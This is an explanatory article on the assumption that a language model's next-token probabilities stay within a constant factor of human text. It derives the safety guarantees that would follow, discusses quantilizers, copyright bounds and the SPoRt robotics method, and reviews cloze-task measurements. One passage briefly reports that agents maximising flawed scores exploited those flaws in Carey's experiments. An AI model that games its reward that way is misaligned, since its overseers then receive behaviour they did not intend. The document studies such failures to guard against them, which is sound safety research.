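# Can a language model's next-token probabilities be assumed to stay within a constant factor of human text?

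## What does it mean for a model to stay within a constant factor of human text?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Some arguments for the safety of language models depend on the assumption that none of these probabilities exceeds a fixed multiple, c, of the probability that a human writer would continue the text the same way. If hardly anyone would answer a given question with a threat, a model that satisfies this assumption will hardly ever answer it with a threat either. The assumption is appealing because nobody has to list the bad outputs in advance.

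The assumption's exact wording affects both the factual question of whether real models satisfy it and the mathematical question of how much safety it would provide. Replacing "every token" with "the whole answer", or "never" with "on average", produces a quite different claim.

### Tokens and the chain rule

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. The context is the prompt plus the response so far. For each context, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and together are called the next-token distribution. To produce a response, software picks a token at random according to this distribution, appends it to the context, and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a special token that ends the response.

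The probability of a whole response then follows from the chain rule. For a prompt x and a response of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is "The soup was". The model gives "hot" a probability of 0.86, "and" a probability of 0.20 after "hot", and "salty" a probability of 0.05 after "hot and". The continuation "hot and salty" has probability 0.86 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0086.

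Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that any distribution over whole documents is exactly equivalent to a set of next-token distributions. So human writing has next-token probabilities too, even though no writer computes them. The human reference, h(token | context), is how often a fixed population of writers would continue a given context with a given token. Choosing that population is harder than it sounds, but for now we assume someone has done it.

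### The one-sided and the two-sided assumption

Call p divided by h, for the same token after the same context, the per-token ratio. The one-sided assumption sets an upper limit on it. For every token and every context,

p(token | context) ≤ c · h(token | context)

The constant c, the ratio bound, cannot be below 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. At c = 1 the model and the humans coincide. The two-sided assumption keeps this upper limit and adds a lower one:

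p(token | context) ≥ h(token | context) / c

The upper limit stops a model from overproducing text that humans rarely write. If one writer in a million would continue a sentence in some way, a model with c = 10 does so at most ten times in a million. The upper limit barely restricts omissions, though. With c = 10, a model may drop a token entirely even when 90% of writers would choose it, since the remaining 10% of human probability, multiplied by ten, is enough to fill the whole distribution. The lower limit prevents such omissions by requiring the model to produce everything humans write, including rare words and minority opinions, at no less than 1/c of its human frequency.

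Safety arguments mostly rely on the upper limit alone, and alignment researchers have used this one-sided form before. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyses the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It ranks human demonstrations by some score and imitates a random one from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as frequent as it was among the demonstrators, so c = 1/q. This limit holds even though the quantilizer drops the lowest-scoring nine tenths of human behaviour. The best-known two-sided condition is differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one record change the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^ε, up or down. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) compare it with their own one-sided definition in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative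 Models*.

The lower limit does not imply the upper one. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) show in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that if every token keeps at least a fraction e^(−δ) of its true probability, then no token can exceed its true probability by more than 1 − e^(−δ), because the probabilities must sum to 1. This limits the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio. If the fraction is one half, for example, the model can give half of its total probability to the tokens humans would write and the other half to a token that no human would ever write.

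If h is zero for some token, then c times h is zero for any c, so the model's probability must also be exactly zero. Standard language models can't produce a zero on their own, because their last step, the softmax, exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the sum, which makes every probability positive. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, holds one language model close to another and assumes that both give positive probability to the same tokens. That assumption is mild for two softmax models, but not for a softmax model and human text. Finlayson and colleagues give "ate" after "I went to the" as an example of a token with zero human probability, and conclude that the model's overestimate, measured as a logarithm, has no upper bound. In Carey's setting, a strategy that ever takes an action with zero human probability loses its performance guarantee.

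Human text arguably gives no continuation a probability of exactly zero, since somebody somewhere will type anything. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar assumption, that every true next-token probability is at least some floor c₀, and describes it as common in the theoretical literature. The one-sided assumption then holds with c = 1/c₀, because p is at most 1 and h is at least c₀. But this c is large. With 50,000 tokens, the floor cannot be higher than 1/50,000, so the guaranteed c is at least 50,000. If the rarest continuation has a human probability of one in a billion, the guaranteed c is at least a billion. Such values are acceptable for the paper's result about learning, which depends on 1/c₀ only through its logarithm, but a safety argument needs c itself to be small.

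In practice, a tiny human probability is nearly as much of a problem for a constant-factor bound as a zero. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, asked Gemma-7B-instruct, a small chat model, for a random English first name. It gave "Anya" about 40% of the time, but the name didn't appear in their sample of American birth records. Birth records only approximate what people would say if asked, and a name missing from a sample may still have a nonzero probability. But if people said "Anya" one time in 10,000, the model's probability would still be about 4,000 times theirs.

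### Surprisal, KL divergence and max-divergence

Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, which turn products into sums. The surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of 0, and an event with probability 0.02 has a surprisal of 3.91 nats. The logarithm of the per-token ratio is the token's surprisal under the human reference minus its surprisal under the model.

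Take a vocabulary of three tokens and the context "The soup was":

| Token | Human reference h | Model p | Ratio p/h | Surprisal under h | Surprisal under p | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| cold | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 2.53 | −1.79 |
| purple | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 1.10 |

The largest ratio is 3, at "purple", so in this context the one-sided assumption holds with c = 3. The two-sided assumption needs c = 6, because the model gives "cold" a sixth of its human probability.

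Max-divergence, which Vyas and colleagues also call the Rényi divergence of order infinity, is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two distributions. From model to human, it is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. (Vyas and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so their values are in bits.) KL divergence is the average log ratio, rather than the maximum, over text from the first distribution. From model to human, the last column is weighted by the model's probabilities, which gives 0.86 × 0.54 − 0.08 × 1.79 + 0.06 × 1.10, or about 0.39 nats. From human to model, the signs flip and the weights are the human probabilities, which gives about 0.57 nats. Both measures depend on the order of the distributions.

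The one-sided assumption turns out to be a limit on max-divergence. If p ≤ c · h for every token, then the logarithm of p/h is at most log c for every token, and so the largest of these logarithms is at most log c. The same steps work backwards. So the assumption amounts to

max-divergence of p(· | context) from h(· | context) ≤ log c, in every context

The constant-factor bound also caps the KL divergence from model to human at log c per token, because the divergence is an average of log ratios that are each at most log c. A cap on that average doesn't cap each ratio, so a low KL divergence doesn't imply a constant-factor bound.

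### Every token, the whole response, the average

"Close to human text" could mean a bound at every token, on the whole response, or on an average. An argument is invalid if it proves one of these bounds and then uses another.

Vyas and colleagues apply their limit to the whole response. They compare the model with a "safe" model trained without access to a given copyrighted work, rather than with a human population, and require p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe(y | x) for every complete output y. The value of k stays the same however long the output is. A limit of c at every token is weaker than a limit of c on the response, because the sequence ratio (the model's probability of the response divided by the human reference's) is the product of the per-token ratios and can reach c^n over n tokens.

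Limiting the ratio of model to human probability for whole responses does not impose the same limit at every token. Suppose people begin an answer with "Honestly" half the time and the model does so 0.5% of the time. After "Honestly", people write "purple" 1% of the time and the model always does. The per-token ratio at "purple" is 100, but the sequence ratio for "Honestly purple" is (0.005 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.01) = 1, because the model so rarely starts with "Honestly". If the model matches people everywhere else, no response exceeds twice its human probability.

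A bound on the average is weaker still. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes KL divergence as the mean of the log ratio and compares it with the tail, which it calls the coverage profile. This is the share of responses from the data that are at least N times as probable in the data as under the model. The coverage profile measures what a model leaves out, so it bears on the lower limit, but the distinction between mean and tail is general. In the paper's experiments on a graph reasoning task, KL divergence kept improving over training while coverage sometimes got worse.

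### Why anyone would assume it

The case for the assumption starts with how developers train a base model, which is a language model trained on a text corpus but not yet trained as an assistant. They adjust it to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average surprisal of the next token in human-written text. This loss equals the KL divergence from human to model plus a constant that training can't change. The loss is lowest when p = h, which makes c = 1, so a loss close to the minimum might seem to imply that c is not far above 1.

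The developer then wants to extend their trust in human writers to the model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which reinforcement learning trains the model to earn a reward, with a penalty for KL divergence from the base model, so that anything very unlikely under the base model stays very unlikely. The developer only needs to trust the human writers to avoid the particular outcomes the developer fears. But the penalty only justifies trusting the final model if the base model can be trusted. The ratio assumption would justify extending the developer's trust in the human writers to the base model.

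Some theory supports the hope that prediction training yields human-like text. Cao and Vempala prove, for recurrent neural networks, that minimising next-token loss can produce a model whose output no test of limited size, looking at k tokens at a time, can distinguish from the training text with an advantage greater than ε. This is a strong result, but the advantage is a difference between probabilities, averaged over contexts from the training text, rather than a ratio. A model can therefore pass every such test and still give a probability below ε to a continuation that people never write.

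The counterexample to the inference from low loss to a bounded ratio takes two lines:

h(a) = 0.999999999, h(b) = 0.000000001
p(a) = 0.999, p(b) = 0.001

The KL divergence from human to model, the part of the loss that training can reduce, is about 0.001 nats, even though the per-token ratio at b is a million. The KL divergence from model to human is also small, at about 0.013 nats. Cohen and colleagues use a version in which h(b) is exactly zero. The divergence from human to model can then be arbitrarily small, while the divergence from model to human is infinite. They add that imitation can typically be expected to make only the divergence from human to model small.

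The training objective favours models with this shape. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain that the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for a word that occurs approaches zero, so a model that cannot separate possible words from impossible ones does best by giving every word a little probability. They idealise a language model as a mixture of the true distribution, which has most of the weight, and a nearly uniform distribution. If the true distribution's weight is at least 80%, their example value, the lower limit holds with c = 1.25, but the upper limit fails at every word with zero true probability.

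Real training can also violate the lower limit. Chen and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose rare side never comes up in the data, so the best-fitting model gives that side a probability of zero. But a safety argument depends on the upper limit, and Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect the worst violations of that limit in unfamiliar situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator in such a situation has to keep meaningful probability on actions its demonstrators would never take, because its data doesn't rule them out.

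## What guarantees follow if the assumption holds?

If the one-sided assumption holds, so that no per-token ratio exceeds c in any context, it limits how often the model can produce any given kind of response, such as insults, wrong dosages or pages copied from a novel. The derivation uses only the chain rule and addition.

### The event bound

Take a prompt x and a response y of T tokens. The chain rule makes the model's probability of y a product of T next-token probabilities, and each of them is at most c times the human probability of the same token:

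p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · …
≤ c · h(y₁ | x) · c · h(y₂ | x, y₁) · …
= c^T · h(y | x)

An event E is a set of responses, for example all the responses that contain an insult. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members. Adding up the inequality over every response in E gives the event bound:

p(E | x) ≤ c^T · h(E | x)

If the responses differ in length, T is the length of the longest, because c is at least 1 and shorter responses have smaller factors. The factor stays small over a handful of tokens, but it grows with every token and eventually makes the bound useless.

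The bound holds for every event at once, including events nobody has thought of. It applies to desirable events too, so if few people can solve a riddle, a model with a small c^T can't solve it much more often than they do. The bound also limits how often the model fails to do something people almost always do. If 99.9% of people answer in the language of the question, the model answers in another language with probability at most c^T · 0.001.

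No proof can give a smaller factor from this assumption alone. Suppose E contains a single response of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.25 for people and 0.30 for the model. Every per-token ratio is then 1.2. The probability of the whole response is 0.25⁵, or 0.00098, for people and 0.30⁵, or 0.00243, for the model. The model therefore produces the response 2.49 times as often as people do, which matches the limit of 1.2⁵. A model reaches the limit only if its probabilities favour E by the full allowed factor at every token, which the assumption permits, though most models probably won't do this.

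### Expected harm and checkers

Some bad responses are worse than others. Let H(y) be the harm that response y does, with H(y) never below zero. Multiplying both sides of p(y | x) ≤ c^T · h(y | x) by H(y) and adding up over all responses gives

average harm under p ≤ c^T · average harm under h

The other corollary is about checkers, such as a filter that labels replies as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose the filter mislabels a fraction ε of human text. The set of responses it mislabels is an event, so by the event bound, the filter mislabels at most c^T · ε of the model's text. A developer could therefore test the filter on human writing to bound its error rate on the model's text.

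For responses of five tokens and c = 1.2, the factor is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.48832. With some invented human figures for a service that sends very short replies to customers, the three guarantees come out as follows:

| Quantity | Human replies | Model replies, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Share that contain an insult | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| Average cost of complaints per reply | $0.50 | $1.24 |
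| Share that the filter mislabels | 2.00% | 4.98% |

The corollary about filters is easy to misapply because the filter's error rate has to be a share of all text, while developers often quote the share of harmful text that a filter catches. Say 1% of human replies are harmful and the filter catches 99% of those. The harmful replies it misses are 0.01% of human replies, so they are at most 0.025% of the model's. But the upper limit allows a model to omit replies, so the model may never produce the harmful ones that the filter would have caught. The filter then catches none of the model's harmful replies, even though there are very few of them.

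Harm also has to be non-negative, or good outcomes can hide bad ones in the human average. If half of people's one-token answers do 10 units of harm and the other half do 10 units of good, the average harm is zero. With c = 1.2 the model can give the harmful answer 60% of the time, for an average harm of 2, and 1.2 times zero is still zero. The guarantee can be repaired if there is a ceiling b on the good that any answer does. Adding b to every harm makes them all non-negative, and subtracting it again after applying the bound leaves

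average harm under p ≤ c^T · average harm under h + (c^T − 1) · b

In the example, b is 10, so the extra term is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which equals the harm the model caused. The guarantee requires a ceiling.

### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers first used this reasoning for agents that choose a single action. Taylor's quantilizer, which picks a random action from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted base distribution, is the case T = 1 with a factor of 1/q. In Carey's exact construction, every action that scores above the cut-off gets its base probability divided by q, every action below gets zero, and the action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability. This remainder is also at most the action's base probability divided by q, because the actions at or above the cut-off have a total base probability of at least q.

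The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, announced her work in the post *New paper*, which illustrates the expected-harm corollary with numbers. A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm, in expectation, as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The harm can be anything the designer forgot to include in the score. In MIRI's example, an agent is told to make money on the stock market, and its designer never mentioned crashes. If the people it imitates rarely do things that crash markets, the quantilizer rarely does them either.

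Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the highest-scoring strategy for a given limit on hidden cost. Under any strategy, some action has the highest ratio of agent probability to base probability, and all of the hidden cost might come from that action. To limit hidden cost, an agent must therefore limit its largest ratio. Given that limit, it scores highest by moving as much probability as it can onto the top-scoring actions, which is what a quantilizer does.

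Carey proves that the quantilizer's guarantee holds when the unstated part of the reward has an upper bound, with the same correction term as above but with 1/q in place of c^T, and that only exact imitation (q = 1) has any guarantee when the unstated part has neither an upper nor a lower bound.

He tested quantilizers trained on human play in three simulated tasks with misleading scores: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and video pinball. Agents that simply maximised the score exploited its flaws in all three, and the quantilizers outperformed them. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theorem gave a guarantee only for pinball, and even that guarantee didn't strictly cover the agents he tested, because a trained network only approximates the quantilizer in the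 theorem.

A quantilizer's base distribution could come from a language model. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers a generative model of what a good person would do. A quantilizer that draws one sample from this model is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because a random good person does neither. Jermyn suggests prompting for an unusually capable person, which makes useful work more likely but changes the base distribution on which the safety argument depends.

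### Penalising the largest ratio

A quantilizer has a fixed q. Taylor has also proposed letting an agent trade its score against its distance from human behaviour, with Rényi divergence as the distance. For an order α, the Rényi divergence of the agent's distribution P from the base distribution Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log of the average of (P/Q)^(α−1) over actions drawn from P

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity, it becomes max-divergence, the logarithm of the largest ratio. The agent picks the P that maximises its average score minus γ times the divergence, where γ sets the penalty for departing from Q. Q would be an estimate of the actions a human would take.

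At infinite order, the best P is a quantilizer. If the largest allowed ratio is t, the best P gives the highest-scoring actions t times their base probability until the total reaches 1, which happens after the top 1/t of the base distribution. At order 1, the KL case, the best P multiplies each base probability by e^(score/γ) and rescales, so an action with a high enough score can have a very large ratio. Only the infinite order gives the event bound directly, with a factor equal to the largest ratio.

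Taylor suggests estimating the penalty from a sample of the agent's own actions and, for the infinite order, using the largest ratio in the sample. This makes training feasible but weakens the guarantee. An action that the agent takes one time in a million and humans take one time in a trillion has a ratio of a million, but it would almost never appear in a sample of a few thousand.

She also points out that the estimate Q can be a poor copy of a human. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve a Sudoku, but the AI can't solve it the way the person does. The AI's imitation of the person will then usually fail to solve the puzzle, and so will an agent whose probabilities are held to a small multiple of the imitation's, even though the bound is working as intended.

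### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues call their limit on whole responses near access-freeness. Let safe_C be a model trained without access to a copyrighted work C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every such work, the divergence of p(· | x) from safe_C(· | x) is at most k. The definition allows different divergences. With max-divergence in bits, it implies for every event E that

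p(E | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E | x)

The proof adds up the inequality over the responses in E, as before, but the factor has no T in it.

Let E be the set of outputs substantially similar to C. The safe model could produce one of those only by luck, and the probability of this is expected to shrink exponentially with the length of the output, so even a large k can give a useful bound. If k is 20 bits, the factor is about a million. But if the safe model would reproduce a certain page with probability 2^−200, the model p does so with probability at most 2^−180, which is still negligible. The size of the factor that a guarantee can tolerate depends on how rare the event is under the reference, and few kinds of harmful text are anywhere near that rare in human writing.

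The guarantee depends on safe_C having had no access to the work. If the training data contains a second copy under another title, removing the first achieves little. Vyas and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates, or training safe_C only on data older than the work.

### SPoRt

The version closest to the token-by-token derivation comes from robotics. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, start from a base policy, a rule for choosing a robot's actions at random, whose chance of violating some safety property in an episode of T steps is at most ε_base. They then allow a new policy that does its task better. If in every state the new policy gives no action more than α times its probability under the base policy, their theorem says that

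chance of a violation under the new policy ≤ ε_base · α^T

The guarantee doesn't require knowing how the robot's surroundings behave. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the surroundings' responses. The response probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The general theorem also allows the surroundings and the starting conditions to change, each by a limited factor, and its bound is the product of all the factors.

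Software also enforces the limit by replacing the action distribution that the new policy proposes at each step with the nearest distribution that respects α. In the test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within a time limit without touching a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave ε_base = 0.009, with 99.99999% confidence. To keep the exponent small, the researchers made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as the simulator's default and cut the longest episode from 100 steps to 21.

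Even so, the theoretical bound climbed fast. It stood at 0.1 for α = 1.12 and reached 1 at about α = 1.25, where it excludes nothing. They then ran 1,000 test episodes at each setting and computed an upper bound on the violation rate from the results, and this stayed at around 0.025 over the whole range. (That figure is higher than 0.009, but fewer runs support only a looser bound. At the same confidence, 1,000 runs without a single violation would still give 0.016.)

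One of the new policies was trained with no regard for the hazard. Its measured bound grew exponentially as α rose from 1 to 100, and at α = 100 its average path went straight through the hazard. The other policy was trained under the ratio limit, and its measured bound was still 0.025 at α = 100, where the formula gives a number about 40 digits long. So two policies with the same ratio limit had very different safety records. The theorem has to cover the worst policy the limit allows, which is one that uses all its freedom to commit violations.

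Performance also improved little within the range where the guarantee was useful. At α = 1.12, successful episodes became 2.1% shorter. At α = 100, where no guarantee remained, they became 14.3% shorter for the policy trained under the limit and 19.3% shorter for the other policy. Cloete and colleagues call the looseness of the bound the method's most obvious limitation.

### What the reference has to get right

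All of these results infer something about the model from the reference, so the reference must itself be acceptable on the event in question. People write a great deal of harmful text, and because the bound is relative, the model's limit scales with the human rate. If 4% of human replies in an angry thread contain an insult, the five-token bound with c = 1.2 allows insults in up to about 10% of the model's replies. Even at c = 1, the guarantee is no better than the human rate.

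The bound limits a harmful output only to a multiple of the rate at which people produce it, so its protection depends on the harm. Hardly anyone could write working instructions for making a nerve agent, so the human rate is tiny and a multiple of it may be tolerable. Many people confidently give wrong medical advice, and the bound lets the model do so at least as often as they do. The prompt matters too. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. The safe model complies, so the definition allows p to comply as well. They think this is reasonable, since a word processor would do the same. Compliance would be harder to accept if a user asked for abuse aimed at a named person and people in the reference population would readily write it.

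The harm must also depend only on the text and the prompt. Suppose 1% of a region's bridges are unsafe, and engineers who have inspected them always answer "Is the bridge safe?" correctly. Human answers are then "yes" 99% of the time and "no" 1% of the time. A model with no information about the bridges can match those frequencies exactly, so that c = 1. Yet it calls an unsafe bridge safe in 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1%, of its answers, and the engineers never do. The harm depends on both the answer and the bridge's condition, but the ratio assumption limits only the probability of the answer. Putting the inspection report in the prompt would fix this, because people would then answer differently for safe and unsafe bridges, and the assumption would apply to each case separately. The robots in SPoRt don't have this problem, since both policies choose their actions from the same observed state.

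The guarantee also requires an estimate of the human rate. The sampling method that Cloete and colleagues use for their base policy would work for text. If N independent samples contain no violation, then with confidence 1 − β the true rate is at most 1 − β^(1/N). For 10,000 harmless human replies and 95% confidence, the human rate is at most 0.03%, and the five-token bound for the model is 0.075%. But these bounds apply to the average over the prompts in the sample. If users send a dangerous prompt a thousand times as often as it occurred in the sample, the bound for the model can be a thousand times higher. The SPoRt theorem includes this factor as its term for changed starting conditions.

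A developer who can sample human replies can usually sample the model's replies too, and more cheaply. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound a model's probability of a harmful response to a given prompt without using a reference. They use Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard way to bound an underlying rate from a count in a sample. They also explore the continuations most likely to turn harmful, which yields a lower bound on the harm probability even when ordinary sampling would rarely find any harm. Such results hold for the prompts tested. The event bound would also extend to untested prompts if the ratio assumption holds there and people given the same prompt would rarely write the harmful reply.

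## Which human probabilities is the model compared with, and can the ratio be measured?

Software can compute the model's probability for each token, but the human probability in the ratio is undefined until someone specifies who the writers are, what task they are doing and what text they can see.

### Writers, task and context

A safety argument could use at least three reference populations: everyone who writes on the web, experts who answer the same prompt, or people whom the developer asks to write the replies an assistant should give. Suppose a user asks "Can I take ibuprofen after two glasses of wine?" and the model begins its reply with "Generally" 30% of the time. With invented human figures, the ratio could vary like this:

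| Reference | Human probability of "Generally" | Ratio for "Generally" | Human probability of "lol" | Model's limit for "lol" if c equals that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text after this question | 0.002 | 150 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Pharmacists | 0.06 | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| People writing as an assistant | 0.15 | 2 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |

On a web page, an anecdote or another question often comes next, so few continuations start with "Generally" and c must be at least 150. Joke replies are also common there, so the resulting upper limit on the model's probability of "lol" is 3, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Pharmacists are a much better reference for this prompt, but c has to hold for every prompt, including requests for poems. People writing as an assistant come closest to the model, partly because the developer can give them the same style rules that it trains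 into the model. The guarantee then depends more on the quality of those rules than on what people ordinarily write.

In real data, the result also depends on which human text the model is compared with. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave chat models the beginnings of Wikipedia articles, or only the titles of threads from the forum "Explain Like I'm 5", and compared the results with the human originals. Llama's text had a higher reading grade than the Wikipedia originals but a lower one than the forum originals. Mistral-Small-24B's Wikipedia articles averaged 1,076 words, compared with 442 for the originals, while its forum texts averaged 200 words, compared with 1,047. So the same model can stop too late compared with one set of human texts and too early compared with another, though here the prompts differed as well as the writers.

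In the chain rule, the human probability of the second token is its share among the people who wrote the first one. Researchers usually estimate this probability by showing the opening to new participants and asking them to continue it, but these participants may not write what the original writers would. Someone who opens with "lol" will probably go on to write something flippant, while a pharmacist asked to continue "lol" may well write something sober. Multiplying the new participants' probabilities gives the distribution of text written in relay, with a different person adding each token. The event bound is also valid for this reference, but h(E) must then be the rate of harm in relay-written text, which a sample of ordinary replies doesn't measure.

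### Why counting in a corpus fails

One could estimate human next-token probabilities by counting what follows a context that occurs thousands of times in human text, but almost no context occurs that often. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) searched the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for token sequences from Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after its cut-off date. The Pile lacked 5% of the two-token sequences and 98% of the ten-token sequences. The longest sequence ending at each position in the newer text that also occurred in the Pile averaged 4.7 tokens.

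A context of ten tokens therefore usually has a count of zero. If it occurs once, counting gives the token that followed it a human probability of 1 and every other token 0. The long sequences that do recur are often boilerplate. Merrill and colleagues found that one model trained on the Pile reproduced 64 tokens of a software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in that dataset. Counting what follows such a passage measures what people copy, so it doesn't estimate what they would write themselves.

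### Asking many people for the next word

The alternative is to show many people the same unfinished text and ask each for the next word. Psychologists call this the cloze task. In the Provo Corpus, about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 short English passages.

*Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) compared these guesses with samples from language models using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common. The average distance from the human guesses was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for the much larger BLOOM and 0.76 for the ChatGPT of the time. When they split the human guesses for each context in two, the halves were 0.42 apart. GPT-2 did worst where the context left many continuations open.

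These distances don't give a trustworthy value of c, because with so few guesses on each side, chance alone produces a large distance. If p ≤ c · h for every word, then h is at least p/c, so the model's excess over the human probability is at most (1 − 1/c) · p. Adding up the excesses gives a total variation distance of at most 1 − 1/c, so a distance of 0.76 would require a per-word c of at least 4.2. But the same calculation gives 1.7 for people compared with people, where the true value is 1 if both halves come from one population. ChatGPT's extra distance still suggests a real gap.

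Training can narrow the gap. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, measured a gap of 0.81 for the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct. Training the model on many human guesses per context reduced the gap to 0.50, compared with 0.44 between people. Training on the original passages, which supply only one next word per context, left the gap at about 0.81. The model trained on many guesses also got worse at factual questions that have a single right answer.

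A larger dataset has 3,085 sentence beginnings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", with at least 100 replies to each. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used it to test the Pythia family of base models. The best-fitting model assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people gave. This breaks the lower limit but doesn't necessarily break the upper one, which depends on where the model's remaining 0.75 goes. If all of it goes to the words that the remaining quarter of people gave, those words have an average ratio of 3. If some goes to words that nobody gave, the ratios for those words could be of any size. An earlier study, *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024), found that most of its models underestimated the probability of human guesses by several orders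 of magnitude, and suggested that web text may be a poor guide to what people guess.

Newer chat models also differ from people. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), people and models completed 846 analogies. Answers from two halves of the human sample were closer in meaning to each other than any model's answers were to the human ones, including those of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. However, many of the answers that only models gave received better ratings than the human answers, so a high ratio can mark an improvement.

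Small samples are a serious problem for ratios in particular. Nair and Oh (2026) note in *Clozing the Gap* that with 40 to 90 replies per context, often nobody guesses the word that actually comes next, so its estimated probability is zero. They smooth the estimates by adding 1 to the word's count and a constant V to the total number of replies. Varying V from 50 to 2,000 made little difference to how well the human data predicted reading times, but it makes a large difference to a ratio. If none of 40 replies contains a word, its estimated human probability is 1/90 with V = 50 and 1/2,040 with V = 2,000. If a model gives that word a probability of 0.05, the ratio of model to human probability is 4.5 in the first case and 102 in the second.

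The two datasets together have fewer than 6,000 contexts, about as many as twenty 300-token chat replies contain. All are in English, and none is a chat prompt with a half-finished reply.

Collecting more human replies has become harder, because participants may use a language model without mentioning it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) warns that this threatens any analysis that treats such replies as authentic human text. If a fraction f of the supposedly human replies come from the model under test, then the measured human probability of any reply is at least f times the model's, so the measured ratio of model to human probability for a whole reply cannot exceed 1/f. With f = 10%, a true ratio of a million would be measured as 10 or less. Expert writing has the same problem. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) cites a report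 that 36% of the abstracts of 7,177 submitted manuscripts contained some AI-generated text, while only 9% of the papers disclosed any AI use.

### Models as stand-ins for people

Since human probabilities are so scarce, researchers often substitute a base model, b, whose probabilities they can compute in any context. This splits the ratio into two factors:

p/h = (p/b) · (b/h)

Software can compute the first factor exactly. Bounding the second requires the same ratio assumption about the base model, and a low training loss doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds.

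Comparing a chat model with the base model instead of with people can make the ratio look too large or too small. If 75% of people give a word and the base model gives it 25% of the time, a chat model that gives it 75% of the time matches people perfectly, yet its ratio to the base model is 3. A ratio that looks too small is more dangerous. Hewitt and colleagues explained that base models spread a little probability over words that people would never use. If people use a word once in a billion times, the base model once in 10,000 and the chat model once in 1,000, then the chat model's ratio to the base model is 10 and its ratio to people is a million.

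Using a second, independently trained model doesn't remove this problem, because two models can make the same mistakes. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared small models with the larger set of human guesses. Pythia-160M's probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with GPT-2's but only 0.43 with the human guesses. Sparse human data accounts for some of this difference. Agreement with people was weakest for the low-probability words, which matter most for a bound on the largest ratio.

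One can also assume a formula that converts a model's probabilities into human ones. In *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) assume that people choose among phrasings of the same answer with probability proportional to the model's probability raised to a power β, which is the same for every prompt. If β is 0.5 and the model gives two phrasings probabilities of 90% and 10%, people choose them with probabilities of 75% and 25%. A modest sample of human text is enough to estimate β, and the formula then gives a human probability for every phrasing. But if β is positive, the formula ranks phrasings in the same order for people as for the model, so it rules out by assumption a phrasing that is the most probable under the model but that no person would write. Ponde and colleagues state that training a model on human text does not imply their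 formula.

For some purposes, such as near access-freeness, the right reference is a model, whether or not it writes like a person. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) notes that the value of such a guarantee depends on the reference model, because a method can stay provably close to a model trained on the whole web and still guarantee nothing about copyright.

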